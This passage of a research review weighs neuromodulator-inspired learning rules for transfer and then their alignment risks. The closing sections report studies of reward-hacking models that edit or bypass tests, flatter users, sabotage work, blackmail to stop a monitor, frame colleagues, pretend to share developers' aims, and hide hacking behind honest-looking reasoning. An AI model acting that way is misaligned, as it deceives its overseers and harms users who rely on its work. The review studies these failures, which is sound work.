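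Other researchers applied modulator networks to reinforcement learning. Nicolas Vecoven and others (2020) let one network set how sharply and how readily another network's neurons respond, and tested this design on navigation tasks. Eseoghene Ben-Iwhiwhu and others (2022) added a modulating component to two existing meta-learning methods and improved both.

Costacurta, Bhandarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, looked more closely at what the modulator does. They built the main network's weights from a few fixed patterns and let a small modulator network turn each pattern up or down:

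$$W(t) = \sum_k s_k(t)\, \ell_k r_k^{\top}$$

The table of connection strengths, W, is the sum of fixed patterns ℓ_k r_kᵀ, each multiplied by a modulator signal s_k between 0 and 1. Suppose two patterns contribute 0.6 and −0.4 to a particular connection. Its strength is 0.6 when the signals are 1 and 0, −0.4 when they are 0 and 1, and 0.1 when both are 0.5. The connection can therefore switch from excitation to inhibition within a task without any change to the stored weights. The modulator here controls how the network behaves, and all the learning happens through ordinary training.

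Costacurta and colleagues trained networks to measure and then reproduce four time intervals, and tested them on shorter and longer ones. Across ten networks of each kind, the modulated networks made smaller errors on both trained and untrained intervals than plain networks with the same number of parameters. The plain networks did worst on short intervals. When the researchers froze each of the modulator's three signals in turn at its starting value, performance fell every time. With one particular signal frozen, the network could no longer match the speed of its output to the length of the interval.

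They also tested four related tasks in which the network saw an angle and had to report either that angle or its opposite, either while it was still visible or from memory. They trained the networks on every task except reporting the opposite angle from memory, then froze the main network and retrained only the modulator on that task. For comparison, they retrained the input connections of a plain network, which have more parameters than the whole modulator. Both kinds of network had learned the first three tasks, but the modulated ones reached high accuracy on the fourth more consistently.

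This shows that a modulator can recombine old skills, but the new task was favourable because the networks had already learned to remember an angle and to reverse one, and only had to do both at once. The modulator also needed retraining on the new task, which is weaker transfer than working on it without retraining.

### Rules written by hand from theories of the brain

The modulators described so far learned what to signal, whereas OpAL\*, a model of the striatum and its dopamine supply, uses a dopamine formula written in advance. In *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, Jaskir and Frank (2023) designed the model to find the best option both where rewards are common and where they are rare.

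The model learns an expected reward V(a) for each action and computes the prediction error δ = R − V(a), where R is the reward. The error then trains two sets of weights. G stands for the D1 neurons and records an action's benefits. N stands for the D2 neurons and records its disappointments:

$$G(a) \leftarrow G(a) + \alpha\, G(a)\, \delta \qquad\qquad N(a) \leftarrow N(a) - \alpha\, N(a)\, \delta$$

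Each weight appears in its own update, so large weights change faster. With a learning rate α of 0.2 and two errors of +0.5 in a row, G rises from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.21, and N falls from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.81. Because of this, G becomes good at telling apart options that often pay, and N at telling apart options that seldom do. The agent combines them as

$$\text{Act}(a) = \beta\big[(1+\rho)\, G(a) - (1-\rho)\, N(a)\big]$$

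and chooses with a probability that rises with Act. The dopamine level, ρ, depends on how rich the environment is. The agent keeps a running estimate, p̂, of how often it is rewarded, whatever it chooses. Once it is confident that p̂ lies above or below one half, it sets ρ = k(p̂ − 0.5), where k is a constant. Until then, ρ is 0.

Suppose rewards are rare, with p̂ = 0.25 and k = 2, so ρ = −0.5. With β = 1, the better of two options has G = 0.5 and N = 2.0, and the worse one has G = 0.45 and N = 2.4.

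| Dopamine level ρ | Act, better option | Act, worse option | Chance of choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.53 | 57% |
| 0 | −1.50 | −1.95 | 61% |
| −0.5 | −2.75 | −3.38 | 65% |

Low dopamine helps here because it emphasises N, where the two options differ most.

Ordinary learners struggle when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent starts by valuing every slot machine at 0.5, and the best machine pays out 30% of the time. Playing it lowers its estimate towards 0.3, below the estimates for machines the agent has hardly tried, so the agent switches to worse ones. If the best machine pays out 80% of the time, its estimate rises and the agent keeps playing it.

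Jaskir and Frank simulated sets of two to six slot machines in a rich environment, where the best machine paid 80% of the time and the others 70%, and a lean one, where the best paid 30% of the time and the others 20%. They compared OpAL\*, in which dopamine changes, with the same model with ρ fixed at 0, giving both the same settings in each comparison and testing a large grid of settings. OpAL\* did better on average at every number of machines and every length of learning. In the lean environment, its advantage roughly doubled as the number of machines rose from two to six.

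Changing dopamine helped only because the two sets of weights, G and N, had become specialised. When the researchers removed G and N from their own updates, the two sets became redundant and dopamine hardly affected the choices. Adding the dopamine signal to an ordinary learner would therefore help very little.

Jaskir and Frank also tuned two standard methods separately for each environment. Q-learning learns the average reward of each action, and the upper confidence bound method adds a bonus for options the agent has seldom tried. Even with their best settings, both did worse than OpAL\*, most clearly with six machines and few rewards. Jaskir and Frank checked that these settings were not at the edge of the grid, which would have suggested that better ones lay outside it. When each model had to use one group of settings for both environments, OpAL\* ranked the best option correctly about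 as often in the lean environment as in the rich one, but Q-learning did not.

In a somewhat different task, the model chose between a guaranteed reward and a gamble for twice as much. Changing dopamine improved its choices here too, and helped more when the gamble was a bad one. But all these problems are small, with rewards that either arrive or do not, and the formula relies on this. A threshold of one half makes sense for a reward rate between 0 and 1, but someone would have to choose a new threshold for a game that awards points from −50 to 1,000.

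Lee and colleagues make a different case for transfer. Their agent sets its learning rate and the randomness of its choices from two kinds of uncertainty, and they left it untuned while tuning the rival methods. One rival made its choices in the same way but with a fixed learning rate and inverse temperature. The researchers tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and 0.25 was best for both settings. This rival is close to their own agent without its modulators, so the agent's lower losses are reasonable evidence that the modulation helped.

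The comparison with the other baseline is less secure. That baseline was a version of the upper confidence bound method that gradually discounts its counts of how often it has tried each option. The researchers tested four discount rates, and the slowest performed best, so an even slower one might have done better.

Lee and colleagues also simulated interference with one modulator. In a task with two options that occasionally swapped payouts, they made the agent's choices more random around each swap. The agent chose correctly 57.6% of the time during these periods, compared with 78% without interference. The extra exploration did not always speed up learning after a swap, because it reduced the agent's uncertainty sooner, which lowered its learning rate. When they held the learning rate constant, the extra exploration did help. Two modulators that each make sense alone can therefore work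 against each other when they depend on the same quantity.

The agent has been shown to work only on slot machines. Lee and colleagues designed a series of rooms in which the agent must pick one of two keys, guided by a cue that is sometimes wrong, while the map and the cue change without warning. They proposed this task as a test for a version of the agent built on a deep network, but gave no results.

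In a 2025 case study, Mei and colleagues combined a dopamine-inspired signal for reward with a noradrenaline-inspired signal for flexibility. Together, the signals improved a network's performance on a Go/No-Go task, in which the learner must respond to some cues and hold back on others. This is evidence that the two can work together, but a gain on one kind of task is not evidence of transfer. Mei and colleagues also list several ways to protect old skills without a modulator, such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. A neuromodulated rule meant to prevent forgetting needs to outperform these methods too.

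### Neuromodulator channels in a language-model agent

Designers have begun to add neuromodulator channels to agents built on language models that control an external memory without changing the model's weights. The memory system *ZenBrain* is a cautionary example. Each of its four channels starts at 0.5 and jumps when certain events occur, and the increase then decays with a half-life of five minutes. A rise in either dopamine or serotonin lowers the other. The channel levels determine the system's learning rate, preference for exploring, patience and attention.

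The corrected version of the paper, from October 2026, acknowledges that no part of the working system uses any of these four numbers, so removing the channels would not affect the system.

The paper also describes a simulation in which removing the channels has a large effect. The simulated memory holds several hundred facts that fade over several weeks, and the quality score is the share of facts that survive multiplied by the precision of the top five search results.

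| Simulated load | Change in quality without the channels |
|---|---|
| 300 facts, 45 days, slow fading | −0.1% |
| 400 facts, 50 days, faster fading | −34.8% |
| 500 facts, 60 days, fastest fading | −83.0% |

At the heaviest load, removing the channels cut the share of surviving facts from 78% to 13%, while search precision rose slightly. The loss therefore came entirely from forgetting. But the simulation used simple stand-ins for the system's components, and removing one that preserves memories is bound to matter when the simulation makes memories fade. With ten simulated runs, the differences also did not reach the paper's significance threshold for 15 comparisons.

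In the study in the first row, 14 of the 15 components appeared to do nothing at a light load when the researcher removed them one at a time. Five of the 14 could not have affected the score in this simulation at any load, and removing a sixth raised quality at the heaviest load. Removing any of the other eight, including the neuromodulator channels, lowered quality at heavier loads, so the remaining components had made up for the loss at the light load. Removal tests run only under easy conditions can therefore make a useful modulator look worthless.

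On a real benchmark of 500 questions about long conversations, *ZenBrain* answered 47.7% correctly, compared with 48.4% and 47.2% for two rival memory systems without neuromodulator channels. However, this score is not evidence for the channels, because it came from a short program for ranking search results, separate from the full system. On another benchmark, that program gave the same results as a plain similarity search once the researcher removed two small additions.

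### Results on the four questions

| Model | New tasks, same family | Different family | Plain network for comparison | Modulator removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miconi and colleagues, cues and maze | Yes, new cues or reward location each episode | No, a new rule for each task | Yes, it failed the cue task | Yes, lower reward |
| Miconi and colleagues, language | No, one collection of text | No | Yes, equally tuned | Yes, most of the gain disappeared |
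| Jaskir and Frank | Yes, rich and lean, two to six options | Partly, a gambling task | Yes, tuned for each environment | Yes, worse on average |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes, payouts changed without warning | No | Yes, only the rivals were tuned | Nearly, a similar learner with fixed settings did worse |
| Costacurta and colleagues | Yes, but the fourth task needed retraining | No | Yes, same number of parameters | Yes, worse when frozen |
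| *ZenBrain* | Simulated loads only | No | Level with two rivals, without using the channels | Large loss in simulation, none in the working system |

Most of these models cope with new tasks of a familiar kind, and removing the modulator usually makes them worse. Evidence is lacking for tasks from different families. The gambling task comes closest to such a test, but it resembles a slot machine with a second option that always pays.

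### A learned rule that copies no biology

The best evidence that a learning rule can transfer from one family of tasks to another comes from DiscoRL, a rule with no neuromodulators. Junhyuk Oh and others at Google DeepMind published it in Nature in 2025. They wanted a machine to discover a reinforcement learning rule instead of having people write one by hand.

The rule is a neural network. It takes part of an agent's experience as input, including the rewards and the agent's policy and predictions, and outputs targets. The agent then adjusts its policy and predictions towards these targets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides that the agent should predict future reward. Here, some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, and the rule can make them represent whatever helps the agent learn.

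The researchers ran many agents on 57 Atari games and used gradient descent to adjust their learning rule so that agents trained with it earned more reward. They then froze the rule and used it to train new agents. On Atari, the new agents beat those trained with any existing rule. They also beat the best published methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, although the rule had not been tuned on those games. A rule discovered on a wider set of 103 environments did better on some other unseen benchmarks, so variety in training seems to help a rule generalise.

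These agents carry over a way of learning from Atari but no skills, so each one still has to learn its game. In Doya's 2002 proposal, neuromodulators control how an agent learns. The new benchmarks are also still games with a score, which is a broad but limited range of tasks.

DiscoRL's rule learned from dozens of complex games, while none of the neuromodulated models above trained on more than a few kinds of small task. Its advantage may come entirely from this broader training, so it does not show that biology is a hindrance. Researchers could train a modulator network in the same way. A network that takes an agent's experience as input and outputs a separate learning target for each part of the agent already does much of what a modulator does.

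### What the biology adds to context input and meta-learning

The simplest alternative to a neuromodulator is an ordinary network that receives its context as an extra input and trains on many tasks. The cue task in *Backpropamine* compares the two. The plain recurrent network received its last response and last reward as inputs, and trained on the same stream of changing tasks as the modulated network. In principle it could have stored the target cue in its activity, without changing any connections. It failed and the modulated network succeeded, so on that task the modulator provided something that context input and meta-learning did not.

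This is probably because a modulator multiplies the input, while an extra input only adds to the output. Take a single unit with input x and context c. If the context is an ordinary input, the output is y = wx + vc. The context shifts y, but raising x by 1 always changes y by w. If the context modulates the weight, the output is y = (w + mc)x. With w = 0 and m = 1, raising x by 1 increases y when c is +1 and decreases it when c is −1. The unit can then respond in opposite ways to the same input in a pantry and a workshop. A plain network with enough layers can learn to imitate this, but it needs many units to do the multiplication.

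Multiplication does not have to be modelled on biology, however. Costacurta and colleagues gave their networks a list of 25 numbers and tested whether they could return the one at a given position. Plain recurrent networks mostly failed and modulated ones succeeded, but so did the LSTM, a 1997 design that uses learned gates to decide what to keep in memory. Costacurta and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, an LSTM can reproduce the behaviour of their modulated network, so for this kind of task engineers have been using something equivalent to a neuromodulator for decades. *Backpropamine* did improve an LSTM by adding a modulator, but by less than 2%.

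Biology's most distinctive contribution has been to suggest which quantities to measure. OpAL\* learns benefits and disappointments separately and shifts between them as rewards become more or less common, which few engineers would have thought of doing. Removing either part made it perform worse. Lee and colleagues similarly took their two kinds of uncertainty from a theory of acetylcholine and noradrenaline.

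Such formulas need no training tasks, whereas DiscoRL needed dozens of games to learn its rule and ANML needed many classes of character. An agent can measure its own uncertainty and how often it receives a reward even in an environment for which nobody has collected similar tasks. The formulas still need some tuning, though, because OpAL\* and the formula of Lee and colleagues for the randomness of choice both work best when rewards come on a certain scale.

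## Would a signal that transfers also carry the intended aims?

In tests of transfer so far, a rule passed if an agent using it collected more reward on a task the rule had not been tuned for. These tests did not check whether the reward matched what the designers wanted. If the reward is flawed, an agent that adapts faster will also find the flaw faster.

### Learning well and wanting the wrong thing

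Suppose an assistant answers customers' questions, and its reward is the customer's rating, from 0 to 1. It can answer honestly or flatter the customer. In the office where it trains, customers can check the answers, so honest ones earn 0.8 and flattering ones 0.3. It then moves to an office where nobody can check, and honest answers earn 0.6 and flattering ones 0.9.

Suppose this agent's learning rate rises with surprise, as in the work of Lee and colleagues, and reaches 0.5 after the move. After two answers of each kind, its value for flattery has gone from 0.3 to 0.75 and its value for honesty from 0.8 to 0.65, so it now prefers to flatter. With a fixed rate of 0.1, the values would be 0.41 and 0.76, and the agent would still answer honestly, at least for a while. The modulator correctly detected that old experience was out of date and sped up learning, and the customers got worse answers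 as a result.

This is specification gaming, in which the reward function rewards something the designer did not want. Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), gives the example of a program that is rewarded for passing tests and replaces them with a line that always passes. In the opposite failure, goal misgeneralisation, the reward function is as intended but the value function goes wrong, as when the agent in the video game ran past the coin. Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from humans. Many people refuse an addictive drug that would be highly rewarding, because their value function evaluates the plan before any reward arrives. Some people with an addiction take medicine that changes how the drug feels, which is sensible from their point of view, but a programmer who had written their reward function would see this as an agent editing it.

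### Keep updating desires, or stop?

Reducing one of these two failures can worsen the other. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) separates two kinds of learning in a brain-like agent. One updates its picture of the world, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other uses reward to update what the agent wants, and keeps moving its desires closer to the reward function, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, a capable agent could get a high score by kidnapping the families of the people giving the feedback.

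Stopping the second process early would help only if good desires came first, which Byrnes doubts. He expects an agent to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because being caught is what annoys people and produces the penalty. Stopping early would then leave the agent with the wrong desire.

Stopping later has its own problems. The desires that get frozen depend on the order in which the agent acquired them, and perhaps even on the random seed used in training. Byrnes is more worried about what happens to the concepts behind the desires. Suppose the designers have made an agent want "human flourishing". That concept is a loose bundle of associations that usually occur together, and a new technology could separate them. When that happens, people consult their social instincts again to work out how they feel. An agent with frozen desires and no such instincts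 can't do this, and might settle the matter almost at random. Byrnes adds that people underestimate this risk because, when they ask whether something counts as flourishing, they are really asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept can hardly fail for them.

Neuromodulator-like signals can both cause this problem and limit it. Prediction errors drive an agent's desires towards the reward function, and an engineer could stop this by setting the learning rate to zero. Selective gating is a middle option that allows learning only in some situations. Byrnes thinks human compassion works this way. In his account, the learned predictors that recognise another person update only when someone is physically present. At other times their learning rate is zero, but they still make predictions.

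Byrnes illustrates the benefit with a button that would give the presser a bubble tea but destroy a planet of happy aliens, far out of anyone's sight. Most people would refuse to press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. An agent whose reward depends only on visible behaviour gets no such signal, and each time it breaks a rule undetected, it learns that breaking rules is rewarded. One commenter guessed that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that fear of being caught explains more of human decency than social instinct does. Byrnes largely agreed, but his argument only requires that some people refuse, which would show that such a reward function is possible.

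Byrnes later decided that he had overstated the gate's importance. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that pausing updates by itself produces things like phobias. The aliens' protection comes from a reward that responds to the agent's belief about whether they are happy. A gate can only preserve a good aim that the reward has already supplied.

That post leaves the dilemma open, though Byrnes leans towards continued updating because that is how humans already live. He would reduce the danger by having the agent reason about new technologies and advise people before anyone deploys them, which would delay some shifts in its concepts. He also hopes that the agent would use foresight to protect values it cares about, as he does when he avoids cigarettes to prevent addiction, though an agent with bad values could protect those in the same way.

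A commenter on the 2025 post was more optimistic, because models such as Claude Opus already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral intuitions learned from human writing and from training on written principles. The commenter also thought that morality learned from text might be better than instinct, since for most of history people lived alongside slavery without objecting. Byrnes replied that today's language models are basically fine because they imitate people. But he expects reinforcement learning to influence them more over time, and he expects that brain-like systems won't learn by this kind of imitation at all. The two therefore disagree mostly about how developers will train future systems.

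### Which beings count, and what power does to norms

To avoid a ruthless agent, Byrnes proposes starting from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and he lists several ways copying them could fail. Sympathy Reward alone could produce an agent that maximises pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward is supposed to counteract this by making the agent care about norms and its own character.

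The agent also has to apply its sympathy to the right beings. If it leaves some out, it may be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. It may also include too much and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Human instincts reliably respond to family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about flies. Byrnes would train an artificial detector on human faces and speech and leave animals to benefit from people's concern for them, so their welfare would depend on how much people care. The agent could also come to exclude someone it once included, because the urge to look away from suffering would give it a reason to do so.

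Byrnes found it harder to decide whether norm-following would survive a large difference in power, and he argues both sides. On the pessimistic side, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable agent could think of lies that nobody would ever catch, so picturing this would no longer deter it. An agent that wanted admiration could also get it by brainwashing people. On this view, the desire for approval restrains people only when they have roughly equal power.

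The optimistic reply is that approval also produces pride, which does not need an audience. Some people care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they have no reason to brainwash someone who doesn't exist. Byrnes also noticed that he fears being caught in lies that nobody would mind, yet happily disagrees with people in public when he is sure he is right, which suggests that he is motivated by an image of himself as honest. He concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way.

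An agent rewarded with a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest, because that is easier to learn than being honest. Byrnes would rather start with an innate pleasure in understanding things and let it develop into pride in being truthful. He has only a rough idea of how this happens in people, and he says he expects his plan to fail, though less badly than the alternatives.

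Another worry is that the desire for good outcomes will slowly override the desire to follow norms by shifting the norms themselves. The optimistic reply is that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would dominate everything else and an extremely weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should work. Nobody knows where that range lies. Engineers could look for it by adjusting the weight on sympathy, but tests on a weak agent may not reveal the right setting for a powerful one.

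Safe motives may not need to resemble human ones so closely. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. This is a much weaker requirement, although the paper acknowledges that an agent with long-term goals might still find a way round its other motives.

### One reward, different lessons

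Researchers can study how a language model's aims depend on the context of a reward by keeping the reward the same and changing the text around it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a grader to get a high score. They gave models information about several hacks, then trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the models that learned to hack also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Three measures reduced it: preventing the hacks, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which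 means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program would fail these tests, but a model could pass by, for example, ending the program before they ran. They then put the trained models in unrelated situations, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misbehaviour. With a prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still hacked but behaved about as well as models that had never learned to.

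The three-factor rule loosely illustrates this. The reward for passing the tests is M, and it is the same in both cases. If the prompt forbids the hack, the activity just before the reward includes something like "ignore what the developers want", and the reward strengthens it. If the prompt allows the hack, the preceding activity is closer to "do what I was told". What the agent learns therefore depends on the traces. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues found that identical bursts of dopamine taught rats different things depending on where they arrived.

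Jose and Stastny also tried to change what the model would learn by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. They then ran the same reinforcement learning without the prompt. The model spoke well of hacking and defended this view in debate, but its scores after training were 0.37 to 0.55, worse than with no treatment. Documents that linked hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning did shift the model's reasoning after it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In this case, the old one was the link between hacking and bad character, which the model had presumably absorbed from human writing. They tested only one model and one training environment.

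Permission given in the prompt also has a weakness, because what the model learns can stay tied to that prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with confident falsehoods, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had been trained on another model's falsehoods, and 11.6% if it had been trained on its own. Training on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, and in that case prompts with a similar or opposite meaning triggered no misalignment.

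In another of their experiments, the training data taught GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers to such questions. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the identity back. Ordinary safety tests would have missed this behaviour because they do not include the trigger.

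Ariana Azarbal and colleagues study a related method, recontextualisation. The model produces its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them as if the prompt had permitted it. This is meant to reduce the number of hacks in the data and prevent any that remain from teaching the model to disobey.

The spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour is itself inconsistent. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's study on open models at the UK AI Security Institute, and most of the misbehaviour they saw came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks and gave no hints about the hacks:

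| Study | Models | How the models learned of the hacks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and others | Claude | Invented documents or hints in the prompt | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Invented documents, hints in the prompt, or both | Uneven, up to 14.8% on average and 71% on one test |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 | Hints in the prompt | Clear |
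| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Their own exploration | Almost none |

In the last study, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, and both models hacked more than before on some unfamiliar tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. Telling the models during training that hacking was evil did not make them misbehave more widely either, although training then rewarded disobedience. This counts against a simple version of the trace explanation. In the UK replication's inoculation tests, a prompt that invited hacking went with the most misbehaviour on average, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars make this hard to interpret.

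None of these models had a neuromodulator-like signal, so the results do not show how a modulated agent would behave. The spread probably also depends on training on human writing, in which cheating is associated with other bad conduct. An agent trained only in mazes has no such associations. The experiments establish only that the size and timing of a reward do not determine what aim a learner takes from it. An engineer who copied dopamine's prediction error exactly would therefore still not know what aim the agent had learned.

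### Needs that can be satisfied

Bounded needs are another proposed safeguard, since an agent that has had enough has less reason to exploit a flaw to get more. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues have built benchmarks for this, including small grid worlds in which an agent must eat and drink enough without overdoing either. In *BioBlue* (2025), they gave language models long simulated tasks, such as keeping a quantity near a target or balancing two objectives. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they then began to maximise one quantity without limit while neglecting the others, and they usually did not recover.

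A model that can explain what "enough" means may therefore still fail to act on it for long. But these models learned about their needs from text, and nothing inside them reduced the value of food as they got more of it. The tests are a reason for caution about describing bounded needs to a model trained in other ways, but they are weaker evidence about an agent with need weights built into its values.

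### Do separate signals help people correct an agent?

Combining many values in one number loses information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that training reduces complex human values to simpler stand-ins, such as a single score, and that this leaves a lasting gap between the two that models can exploit. Using several signals would lose less information, but each would still be a stand-in, and adding more gives an agent more flaws to look for.

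Which effect is stronger depends largely on how the agent combines the signals. Suppose a coding assistant has one signal for tests passed and another for user satisfaction, and honest work earns 7 on each. The assistant finds a way to edit the test counter, which raises the first signal to 30, but the user gets a useless program and the second falls to 0. A plain sum gives 30 for cheating and 14 for honest work. An operator who saw only the total would think the assistant had improved, and seeing the two signals separately would help them find the problem. But the assistant would still cheat, and every further signal it could edit would give it another way to do so.

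If each signal is capped at 8, as a bounded need would be, cheating earns 8 + 0 = 8 and honest work still earns 14. To beat honest work, the assistant has to fool both the tests and the user, which earns 16. With caps, each extra signal makes cheating harder, as long as one trick can't corrupt them all. But caps also leave the agent with no incentive to make real improvements above the cap, which is a serious drawback for some tasks.

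Separate signals would also let engineers handle Byrnes's dilemma differently for each one. A robot's battery reading is hard to misinterpret, so the value function trained on it could keep updating indefinitely. Human approval is easier to manipulate, so a gate could allow updates only when the designers trust the rating. Using a neuromodulator-like gate this way is better than using it to switch off all learning at once, but someone would still have to work out when to trust a rating.

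Adjusting the signals may not be as simple as changing a weight, either. Byrnes suspects that leaving out a major emotion such as spite could damage an agent's ability to simulate how people feel, and with it the sympathy he wants to keep. An operator can turn down a weight, as in Millidge's argument about steering an agent the way hunger does, but this does not correct values the agent learned from a flawed signal.

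On balance, separate signals with limits should make the reward easier to inspect and correct, while a plain sum of many signals may make it easier to game. Neither design gives direct access to what the agent has learned. The models that Jose and Stastny trained on documents passed every test of their stated beliefs but then generalised badly. Golechha and colleagues found that a model penalised for drifting from its original behaviour could learn to hack while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. An operator could read every signal in such an agent correctly and still mispredict what it would do in a new situation.
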